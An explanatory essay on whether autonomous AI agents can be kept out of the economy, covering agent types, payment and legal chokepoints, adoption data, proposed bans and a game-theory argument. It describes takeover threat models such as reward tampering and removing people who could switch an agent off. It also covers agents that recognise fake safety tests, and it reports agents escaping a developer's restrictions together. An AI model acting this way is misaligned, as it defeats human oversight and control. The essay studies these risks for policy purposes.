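# Can autonomous AI agents be kept out of the economy, or only made costlier and easier to observe?

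## What AI agents do in the economy and where they could be stopped

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying or paying, to complete a goal. A program that picks a television, fills in the delivery address and pays for it is an agent, but a chatbot that only recommends one is not. By the end of 2026, agents were placing orders at many online shops, and a handful were running small businesses. Some people who study the risks of AI want to keep at least some agents out of markets. Others doubt that this is possible and expect rules only to make agents costlier to use and easier to watch. Much of the disagreement depends on whom an agent works for and who can refuse it along the way.

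### Whom an agent works for

DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper from a forum of four UK regulators, sorts AI services into five levels of autonomy. The lowest is a tool that does only what its user asks in the moment. An assistant plans a few steps and leaves the execution to the user, an operator finishes a bounded job once someone authorises it, and a collaborator starts work by itself but needs approval for big decisions. The highest is an "autonomous actor" that manages resources with little human help. The scale doesn't cover whether anyone answers for what the software does, which is what a shop or a bank most needs to know. The person or firm that answers for an agent is its principal, and agents differ a great deal in what sort of principal they have.

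A user-directed agent carries out tasks a person has just asked for, usually through that person's accounts. One example is Meta's Muse, a free personal assistant that appeared in September 2026. Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, found in *Agentic BFCM* (2026) that Muse placed 53% of all agent orders on Forter's network in the week of Black Friday.

A delegated agent runs an account or a business for an owner who does not approve each action. In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run it. Luna orders stock, sets prices, keeps the books and draws up the staff rota. It also interviewed job candidates, found painters through the review site Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them. The owner is still easy to identify, because Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, obtained the permits and legally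 employs everyone who works there, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*.

An ownerless agent holds resources and acts with no person or firm controlling it. Automaton, which the engineer Sigil Wen announced in February 2026, may be the closest example so far. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* describes a program that starts with a cryptocurrency wallet, pays for its own servers and processing from it, sells services to refill it, and stops when the wallet is empty. If the program makes a surplus, it can fund a copy of itself. The project itself claims that a first automaton is already earning money. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an investment newsletter enthusiastic about the idea, concedes that Wen has built an economic wrapper around existing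 models such as Claude and GPT.

The line between delegated and ownerless agents is blurry. In September 2026 an agent called Pip, "about 12 days old", emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin looking for paid freelance work to cover its running costs. *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes taking up the offer. Pip was apparently one of the agents that people set up to run independently on a platform called iLands, so somebody started it and somebody hosts it. If the person who started it stops paying attention, the agent is still nominally delegated but effectively has no owner, and an outsider would struggle to tell when that change happened.

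### One purchase, from instruction to payment

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy a television that suits a games console, for up to $500.

The agent program sends the request to an AI model, which turns it into steps: search, compare, choose, check out. Usually the model runs under its developer's control and the agent's operator rents access, so the developer has the first chance to refuse. The developer can train the model to decline certain tasks, or close the account of a customer who breaks its terms. An open-weight model removes this point of control, because anyone can download its files and run it without the developer's permission. Automaton's agents are still subject to this control. Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402* reports that Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objected that the project's "sovereign"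 agents depend on centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

An agent also needs a computer to run on. A computing provider, typically a cloud company that rents out servers, can turn a customer away or shut a machine down. The shopper with the television never deals with this company, because Meta or OpenAI does. For an agent that pays for its own servers, the provider may be the most important supplier, because the agent stops without a server unless a copy is running somewhere else.

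Next the agent reaches a shop's website. ChatGPT and Google's agent use a commerce protocol, through which the shop gives the agent access to its checkout. Muse and xAI's Grok use the shop's ordinary pages as a customer would, browsing, filling in forms and paying. A shop chooses whether to support a protocol, but it has to detect an agent on its ordinary pages before it can refuse it. The share of agent orders on Forter's network placed through ordinary pages rose from 15% in the week of 7 September to 80% in the week of 23 November. Muse, which Forter first detected on 21 September, presumably accounts for most of the shift. Some shops do restrict agents. Amazon blocked Muse in September, and Gap and Coach let agents browse but not buy, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox*.

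If the shop lets the agent in, an identity check may still stop it. The check may be a login, a code sent to a phone, or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Under newer systems, such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol or Web Bot Auth from the internet company Cloudflare, the agent identifies itself on every request. The shop can then tell which agent is calling, but that doesn't show that the shopper approved this particular television.

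The agent can then pay through a digital wallet such as Link, from the payment company Stripe, which connects it to the shopper's money. For a shopping agent called Instinct, Link generates a virtual card that works only once, according to Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. The shop's payment processor passes the card details to the card network, the network passes them to the bank that issued the card, and the bank approves or declines the payment, usually within seconds. Each of these firms is a chokepoint, a service that many transactions must pass through and that can refuse them. Some banks have begun to restrict agents, but an agent that pays in crypto tokens may avoid the card system altogether. Shoppers can also set limits in advance. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*,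 and any of those caps would block the $500 television.

Contract and property law comes last, and it applies mostly after a purchase has been made. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. A shopper who sends an agent to buy a television can therefore owe the price, and the shopper owns the television, because software is not a legal person and can neither own goods nor be sued. Shops also add their own terms. Target's terms treat whatever an agent buys on a shopper's behalf as authorised by the shopper, according to Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents*,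 so the shopper bears the cost of a mistake.

Under the rule on electronic agents, a contract made by software binds whoever is behind it, but there may be nobody behind an ownerless agent. A seller who insists on an enforceable contract therefore has a reason to refuse to deal with one, though a seller who has already been paid in full may not care.

### Exclusion, friction and observability

Exclusion means making a class of agents unable to take part in a market. A ban in a shop's terms excludes agents only if they then fail to buy. To succeed, an exclusion policy would have to bring completed transactions by that class close to zero and keep them there, including transactions that move to another shop, a borrowed account or another country. This is a demanding test because an agent that needs only enough income to pay for its servers could get by with a single reliable route past the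 barrier.

Friction is any cost, delay or risk that a rule adds to using an agent without making its use impossible. It succeeds if people give up the uses the rule targets and continue the rest. A given cost deters small transactions more than large ones. A one-dollar check would add little to the average agent order in Forter's holiday data, which was $218. The same dollar would stop payments like those the data firm Allium counted on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, which averaged about five cents. Coin-Turk reports that there were 68.3 million of these agent payments, worth $3.7 million in total.

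Observability is how far outsiders can see that an agent acted, what it did and for whom. Success would mean that a shop, bank or investigator could establish all three for a given transaction in time to act. Merchants are a long way from that. In the survey behind PYMNTS's *The Agent Advantage*, 12% of merchants could not separate agents from human visitors at all, and none that sold through its own site or app could consistently trace AI-driven visits to completed sales. Establishing whom an agent acted for looks hardest. Participants in a workshop summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) warned of a "traceability crisis", because agents that work across several tools and organisations can obscure the person or firm behind them. They also expected platforms to demand strict identification if they are liable for losses, and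 customers to be slow to use agents if the liability falls on them.

Know your customer, or KYC, is one of two existing tools that come up in nearly every proposal. It is the legal duty of financial firms to establish who their customers are. A bank collects details such as a name, address and date of birth, checks them against documents or databases, and, if the customer is a company, looks for the people who own or control it. The duty concerns the account holder, so a bank can fulfil it without knowing that software is operating the account.

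In an audit, someone independent of the people who run a system checks its records or the system itself against a stated standard. For an agent, the records would be logs of what it did, with what permission and on whose instruction. Auditors usually check samples after the fact, so an audit directly makes agents easier to observe but adds friction only by making people fear discovery.

### Why market access matters to researchers of catastrophic risk

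Researchers who worry about catastrophes care about market access because an agent with money can buy resources that make it more capable and harder to stop. It can rent computing power to run more copies of itself or a more capable model. It can hire people to do what software cannot, as Luna did when it hired painters. It can also use advertising, lobbying or gifts to influence people who might otherwise shut it down. Some of these purchases raise later income, so a small surplus can compound. An agent without access to markets would have to steal these things or persuade people to give them away, and both seem slower and more likely to attract attention.

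A model by Ely and Szentes, described in *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), formalizes the worry. In the model, machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines multiply faster than one for one, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from machines that work as intended. Prices then fail to direct resources, the mutants spread in every stable equilibrium, and human consumption falls to zero.

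This is a theorem about a stylised economy, and it doesn't give the probability of a similar failure in a real one. The failure comes from the inability to tell one kind of machine from another, which is a problem of observability. The theorem's condition is *perfect* discrimination, and merchants who cannot tell agents from people are far from meeting it.

### How much agents buy, and how well

On every available count, agents carry out well under 1% of online commerce. The cleanest figure comes from Stripe. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) relays a New York Times report that agents placed about $20 million of orders through Link between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion Stripe processed over the same days of 2025, though it somewhat understates the agents' share because Link carries only part of Stripe's agent traffic.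 The consultancy Bain puts agents at 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026). The fraud-prevention firm Accertify saw agent orders at 55% of the retailers it studied, but Coin-Turk reports that they made up well below 1% of purchases. These are companies' figures, not official statistics, and several of the companies sell services for agent shopping, so they would have reason to publish bigger numbers if they had them.

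Purchases by AI agents are growing fast from almost nothing. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders over the holiday week as in the peak season of 2025, but did not disclose the number for either year. Stripe reported that agents' spending through Link was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the Friday before. Total US online retail spending rose by about 245% between the same two days, from $3.8 billion to $13.1 billion, according to Adobe figures that Coin-Turk also gives. Agents' share of spending therefore probably fell on Black Friday.

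The larger forecasts of agent sales often measure something other than purchases completed by agents. The research firm eMarketer expects agents to complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales in 2026, $1.59 billion in 2027 and $1.76 billion in 2028. Digiday gives the 2030 figure as $2.17 trillion, which is almost certainly an error, since two more years of growth at 11% would give $2.17 billion. Merchants in the PYMNTS survey predict that agents will complete 13% of digital sales within two years. The software company Salesforce forecast that AI and agents would "influence" $75.8 billion of sales in the week of Black Friday, about a fifth of the total. That figure counts people who took advice from an AI system and then made the purchase themselves, so it is a poor guide to how much agents will buy.

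AI agents also do not shop especially well. Visa sent 22 of them on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that met the shopper's needs. NDTV Profit adds that the agent bought something that did not match the request in more than half of the failures, which amounts to at least a fifth of all trips.

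Running a business is harder still. Hadfield and Koh quote a test that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023, in which an agent is given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI agent Luna started with the same sum, though in a physical shop, and had just over $60,000 left after five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Sales came to about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day. Luna itself estimated that it needed $500 a day to break even, and the sales would not cover the rent of $7,500 a month. Luna priced a book at $48 that normally sells for $25. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) recounts that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after losing track of the lateness policy it had written. Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna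 did not reliably follow labour law.

One shop is weak evidence, and other trials have had mixed results. An AI agent running an earlier vending machine went bankrupt after reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports favorably on an agent called Mona at a café in Stockholm, but after only two weeks. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, says that more ruthless models made more money in the company's tests, so Luna's losses may partly reflect its leniency rather than the limit of what current models can do.

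In March 2026 the DRCF regulators judged that most deployed systems were at the assistant or operator level and that the autonomous actor was still largely theoretical. They added that higher-autonomy systems were emerging, often with spending limits and human approval built in. Luna's accounts suggest why full independence is still some way off. Andon Labs paid Anthropic about $20,000 for the model that runs the shop, roughly as much as the shop took in. An agent without an owner would have needed roughly all its sales revenue to pay for the model, before paying for rent, stock or staff.

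## The case for keeping autonomous agents out

People who want to keep autonomous agents out of the economy can accept that today's agents are bad at business. They worry about later agents that are good at it, and about whether anyone could remove those agents once shops, suppliers and customers relied on them.

### Why refuse them at all

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) of an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems that pursue goals autonomously. The computer scientist Michael Cohen argued for this fear more explicitly on the Center for AI Policy podcast in September 2024. His argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that bring it more of a numerical reward. An advanced agent trained this way would be very good at getting reward. To get as much as possible for as long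 as possible, it would have to remove anything that might interrupt the supply, including people who could switch it off. If it could take control, it would therefore probably do so, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

Cohen lists the assumptions behind this. The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and it gathers information whenever doing so is worthwhile. It doesn't rule out in advance that tampering with the source of its reward would count as success, and it can test this without giving up much. Finally, it has some way to win. The assumption about tampering looks weakest. Cohen admits that it is much less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that fed them pleasant experiences, and that nobody knows why people differ from such an agent. Some trained agents might be like people in this respect, and the conclusion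 wouldn't follow for them.

Markets are relevant mainly to the last assumption. Cohen says the intelligence an agent needs to escape depends on the world around it, and people might "sleepwalk into a world" where systems barely smarter than they are can escape. An economy in which software can rent servers, hire staff and hold money is plausibly closer to that world. For someone who accepts Cohen's argument, this is probably the best reason to care about market access as well as training.

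Ordinary financial losses could be permanent too, if the company responsible couldn't repay them. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that an AI company could compensate one customer whose account an agent had emptied, but would go bankrupt if agents emptied millions of accounts. Common Dreams' *'Pause AI Now!' Sanders Says as US Banks Let Agents Operate* quotes him among politicians of both parties who reacted in October 2026 to reports of agents in bank accounts.

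*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) notes that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too quickly for people to oversee them in real time. It gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden collapse in share prices usually attributed to automated trading programs. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the alarm ended only because people compared one warning system with another.

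Neither case settles the question for markets. Share prices recovered most of their losses within the hour, and regulators responded with automatic trading halts and let the algorithms stay. In the missile case, people had the chance to refuse, and a spending limit or an approval step could also give them that chance. A more recent incident supports the worry better. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, recounts that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. This is a politician's summary. The incident also happened at a developer, not in a market, but a developer can see far more of what its agents do than a shop or a bank can.

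Cohen argues that governments can't wait for a safe method before they regulate such agents, because nobody knows how to make them safe. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, points out that workers must show identification and businesses must register a name and address, but an AI agent could operate anywhere without doing either. She wants rules in place before agents arrive in large numbers, though she favours registration over a ban. Agents still buy so little that shops and shoppers would lose little by refusing them now. If agents start buying more, more people will stand to lose from refusing them.

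### Stopping agents at the developer

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs", and that governments should tightly control the resources needed to build them. An LTPA, or long-term planning agent, is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The proposal would restrict developers directly and computing providers through the controls on resources.

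The authors doubt that safety tests could replace the ban. A tester can learn whether an agent would escape only by giving it a real opportunity, which is dangerous, or a fake one, which the agent may recognise. Cohen expects fake opportunities to work for a while, perhaps through hundreds of published papers, and then to fail with the first agent that recognises them as fake.

It is hard to say which agents are "sufficiently capable". Cohen suggests listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating how much computation it takes to train an agent with them. In the interview he put the threshold somewhere between "10 to the 20 something" and "10 to the 30 something" operations, and he accepted that any such rule would also cover harmless systems. He would exempt programs that only imitate people. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action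 sequences* (2025) proposes looking instead at what an agent does without supervision.

Whether an agent is an LTPA depends on how it plans, regardless of who, if anyone, owns it. The clearest case is an agent told to run a shop profitably for three years. The ban would also cover a user-directed agent with a short task, such as buying a television, if its underlying model were a capable long-term planner. It is unclear whether current models qualify. Cohen said in 2024 that chatbots were reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones". By December 2026, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described models that solved complex, multistep problems independently and had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

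Cohen has also sketched an agent that he thinks could be safe. It works in a sealed room with one person and seeks to maximize only its reward in the current session, which ends before the door opens. He concedes that it could not deal with the economy at high frequency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that is not an agent. Either design could advise people who trade but could hardly trade by itself.

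Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, oppose building agents that write and run their own code. They rank agents on five levels by how much the model decides. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses between paths, picks tools and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code, which they call a fully autonomous agent. Developers of lower-level agents control which code the agent can reach, so they can, for instance, block contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can create security holes that its developers never foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in moving to this highest level. They address developers and do not draft a law.

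Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels counts any agent that creates and executes new code as fully autonomous, which would include ordinary programming assistants. Their text adds "beyond predefined constraints", which might make an assistant acceptable if it runs its code in a closed test environment. Either way, the ban could cover a user-directed agent that writes a small script to compare prices, yet it would oddly exempt an ownerless agent with a wallet and a fixed set of tools. The paper does warn that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. In early 2025 it noted that technology companies had held back agents that buy autonomously for this reason, but companies have since released them.

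The bills in Congress would also apply mainly to developers. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a House version the next day. The House bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Until then, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones. Later systems would need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

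The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which its sponsors have redefined. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and some people would say models already on sale do this. When they unveiled the bill, the definition required an AI to exceed people across most domains, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also cover any system that could disempower humanity, which is close to what Cohen and colleagues want to forbid.

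The pause could affect all three classes of agent, but only through new or modified models. Sanders wrote "Pause AI NOW!" in October 2026 in response to a report that agents were operating inside customers' accounts at large US banks. Those agents presumably ran on models that were already public, so the pause would not have removed them. Senator Mark Warner responded to the same report by promoting his AI AGENT Act, which would set federal rules for agents that act on people's behalf. He said agents with access to a person's bank account or credit card should owe that person "fiduciary-like duties of care".

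Another Sanders bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. That might make servers scarcer for everyone, including ownerless agents.

Both versions of the superintelligence bill were still in committee in November 2026. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but the Associated Press expects AI limits to be hard to pass, partly because President Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him.

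These proposals apply whether or not an agent has an owner, and they would restrict developers rather than transactions at shops or banks. If developers complied, they would stop supplying new agents, but people who had already downloaded an open-weight model could go on using it.

### A separate economy for agents

Tomašev and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind, consider a barrier between the human economy and a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. The sandbox could arise by design or by accident, and it could be more or less permeable, depending on how much events inside it affect the human economy and vice versa. If it were unplanned and fully permeable, agents would be taking part in the ordinary economy, which is roughly where the researchers think current trends lead.

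A less permeable sandbox might have its own currency, with some human oversight of exchanges into dollars or euros. If the agents' trading caused a crash, most of the damage would then stay inside the sandbox. In one of the paper's examples, two assistants want to book the same accommodation for different users. One gives way, and the other compensates it with agent currency that it can spend on a later request. The compensation can stay inside the sandbox, but the room, the guest and the hotel that has to be paid are all outside it.

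The authors therefore concede that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". They add that isolation could only be partial, and would depend on how much of the economy ran through the sandbox. Isolation therefore cannot exclude every agent, but it has narrower uses. For example, the authors suggest that agents for higher-risk sectors might first be tested in a sealed environment.

The exchange between currencies would also be a chokepoint. User-directed and delegated agents could pass through it with their principals' money. If only identified people could exchange money, an ownerless agent might earn plenty inside the sandbox and still be unable to pay for a server outside it. This restriction would fail if a computing provider accepted agent currency directly, and the sandbox proposal includes exchanging agent currency for a computing budget as a possible feature. Keeping permeability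 low is also a collective action problem, because no single company or government could set it alone.

### Laws that deny AI a legal status

Some US states have passed or considered laws that bar AI from being a legal person. Idaho enacted one in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Both laws also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment, and legislators seem to have worried at least as much about lawsuits on behalf of lakes and rivers as about AI.

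Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would go further. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), an AI system could not be a person or a spouse, hold the position of "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in a company, or be "an owner, controller, or title holder to any form of property". Appointing an AI system to a company office would be void, and the law would attribute the system's assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page, and lapses at the end of the year unless both chambers pass it. A 2025 Missouri bill, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act, has nearly the same wording on personhood and company office, according to a summary from the Missouri House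 of Representatives.

The Ohio bill depends on ownership, unlike the proposals to stop developers. Under the bill, no agent in Ohio could legally be ownerless, because somebody would always be responsible for its assets. But a program that holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it whether or not a court recognises the program as the owner.

### A company run by software

The bill would do even less to stop a delegated agent. Suppose someone in Ohio forms a limited liability company, whose owners normally don't have to pay its debts. She names herself as the only owner and manager, opens a bank account and gives an agent the password. The agent sets prices, orders stock and pays suppliers, but the company owns everything and the agent holds no office. Andon Labs runs Luna's shop in much this way. An Ohio court might decide that such an agent was a "controller" of property,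 but the law would then attribute the property to the person responsible, who in this example already owns the company.

Representative Claggett's bill would make the user or owner of an AI system answer for any harm it caused, and an owner who failed to supervise a system that could affect people's welfare or property might be negligent. This could discourage careless delegation, but it wouldn't exclude agents. Claggett may not mind, because he wants to settle who is to blame. He told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed", not a machine that somebody hid behind.

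However, the owner of the AI system might be the LLC itself, with a few hundred dollars in its account. The bill would then let a victim pursue a parent company or key stakeholder by proving one of three things: that someone had deliberately left the company with too little money to pay damages, that someone had used its structure to obscure liability, or that the parent or stakeholder had directly controlled decisions about the AI while hiding behind layers of companies. The victim would first have to find the people involved.

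Hadfield, who also signed the *Science* proposal, doubts that suing the person behind an agent would work well under existing law. Tracing that person may be expensive, and courts rarely hold people responsible for events they could not have foreseen. The Ohio bill would help with foreseeability by making the user or owner responsible for both direct and indirect harm, but it would do little about tracing. Hadfield suggests that lawmakers may eventually have to let people sue the agent itself, an idea that proposals for registered AI companies develop further.

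The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in the mid-2010s that, under some state statutes, a founder could form an LLC, adopt an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraw as its last member. The LLC would still own property and make contracts without any members, so the program would have many of the practical powers of a legal person without being one. Matthew Scherer replied that this misread the statutes and that courts would not accept it. Lynn LoPucki took the possibility more seriously, and argued that one lenient jurisdiction could be enough because states and countries compete to register companies.

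Idaho's and Utah's laws would not clearly prevent Bayern's arrangement, because the legal person would be the company rather than the program. Ohio's bar on programs holding company office might prevent it if a court decided that the operating agreement gave the program a role similar to a manager's. The founder could avoid that dispute by paying someone to be the LLC's member and manager in name only.

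## The case that agents will come in because many people want them

A ban would require many people to give up software that is useful to them, and some people doubt that this would last. They argue that an agent can do more than a tool that only gives advice, so people who use agents gain an advantage over rivals who don't. Because nobody controls adoption as a whole, they expect anyone who holds back by choice to lose ground and eventually start using agents too.

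### From advice to action

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous writer Gwern set out the first part of this argument at length. He was replying to Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that advanced AI could remain a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

Gwern's economic objection to tools is that people slow them down. He relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the overall speedup when only part of a process gets faster. Suppose a person's approval takes up a fraction h of the time needed for a decision, and the software's part becomes s times faster. The whole decision becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/s) times faster, which never exceeds 1/h however large s is. In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system. Even infinitely fast software would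 only double that system's speed, and a rival system that needed no human approval would trade first.

Speed matters much less to somebody buying a television, which takes days to arrive, so a minute spent approving the purchase makes almost no difference. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, distinguishes agents that pay without approval for each transaction from "co-pilot systems", which wait for a person to confirm. Gwern's point about speed is a strong reason to avoid co-pilots in trading but a weak one in most shopping, though a shopper might still get tired of approving dozens of small purchases a week.

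Human involvement can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the programs did most of the choosing, and by about 2007 players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, even clicks on the wrong square. Shopping agents haven't reached this stage. More than two in five of Visa's test trips failed, so a person who checks the order probably still prevents more mistakes than they cause. Gwern expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", which they still are for many purchases.

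Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to look at and try things out. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, but it became better than any person only after it had played against itself. If he is right, a program that has never acted will eventually give worse advice than one that has. But this seems a better reason to build agents than to let them into markets, since AlphaGo learned by acting inside a game and didn't need to take part in the economy.

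Even people who want to stop advanced AI accept that people want agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that AI companies are building agents because agents make business sense and users want them.

### Who wants agents, and why

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, offers a more general explanation of the demand, starting from transaction costs. These are the costs of using a market, such as finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. In 1937 Ronald Coase argued that they explain much about how firms are organised. Transaction costs consist mostly of people's time, and an agent might do the same work for the price of some computing power.

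Demand for agents is "derived", meaning that people want what an agent helps them get, such as a gas grill, rather than the agent's work itself. They will use an agent if it chooses better than they would, but also if it chooses slightly worse and saves them a lot of effort. Agents could therefore spread well before they become good at shopping.

Consumers will probably turn to agents first in markets where they already hire people or rely on a large platform, such as housing, job search and freelance work. Someone who buys a home once a decade deals with professionals who sell homes every week, and an agent could reduce that disadvantage. Agents could also do things that nobody would bother to do in person. Shahidi and colleagues imagine one that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in summer 2027. Tomašev and colleagues cite early experiments in which more capable assistants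 negotiated better deals for their users. If that holds outside the laboratory, people will have a reason to get an agent and to replace a weak one with a better one.

Firms mainly want to save labour. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) write that a better vacuum cleaner still needs somebody in each room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with no workers. The three founded Mechanize, which sells products for automating work, and their essay ends with a job advertisement, so they gain if readers believe them.

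Even firms that strongly want their own agents may refuse other people's. Shahidi and colleagues contrast "bring-your-own" agents, which a customer takes from shop to shop, with "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A platform can steer bowling-shoe agents towards the products that earn it the most. Amazon, which employs one of the paper's authors, blocked Meta's Muse in September.

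Governments want agents partly because they fear other governments. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to supervise its drones, and that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people could audit only afterwards. Barnett and colleagues predict that any nation that refuses AI will quickly fall far behind. Military drones have little to do with whether agents can use shops, but a government that fears falling behind will be reluctant to restrict agents at home while its rivals use them.

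Criminals also have a use for agents. Shahidi and colleagues note that people sometimes act through an intermediary to hide who they are. Disney did this legally when it bought the land for Disney World, because sellers would have raised their prices if they had known who was buying. A fraudster can use agents to post fake listings or run many accounts under false names, and to replace any accounts the platform closes. Fraudsters are also the people least likely to comply with a request not to use agents.

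### Two shops that would rather not

Adopting agents can make sense for each person and leave everybody worse off. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. When an agent can write a tailored letter for every vacancy, employers receive far too many letters and find it harder to choose the right candidate. One applicant who stops using an agent doesn't fix this and just sends fewer applications than everyone else.

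The same thing can happen between firms. Suppose two online shops, A and B, are each deciding whether to let agents set prices and order stock without approval. The numbers below are invented annual profits in millions of dollars, with A's profit first.

| | B holds back | B adopts agents |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| **A adopts agents** | 12, 3 | 6, 6 |

If B holds back, A earns 12 by adopting and 10 by holding back. If B adopts, A earns 6 by adopting and 3 by holding back. A does better by adopting in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both adopt and earn 6 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had held back. The managers could promise each other to hold back, but each would then gain by breaking the promise.

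Now suppose a regulator makes any shop that adopts agents pay 4. Each shop then earns more by holding back whatever the other does, 10 rather than 8 if the other holds back and 3 rather than 2 if the other adopts, so both hold back. With a penalty of 1, both would still adopt. With a penalty of 2.5, each shop would hold back only if it expected the other to, so the outcome would depend on whether the managers believed the rule would last. These penalties are what a shop expects to pay, which depends on its chance of being caught as well as the size of the fine.

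The game gives good reason to doubt voluntary pledges, but no reason to think that an enforced rule must fail. The two best-known advocates of the demand argument allow for such a rule. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, although he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain. Barnett and colleagues write that it may be possible to delay a powerful technology or regulate its use, and deny only that humanity can do without it altogether.

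The conclusion also depends on the invented profits. If both shops earned 11 when both used agents, they would adopt them willingly, and nobody would need a rule. Barnett and colleagues expect something like this on a larger scale, because they think full automation would bring cures for diseases and enormous wealth. Even with the original numbers, the shops' preference for holding back is weak evidence of what is good for their customers. The shops might earn less with agents only because agents compete harder on price, in which case an agreement to hold back would work much like a cartel.

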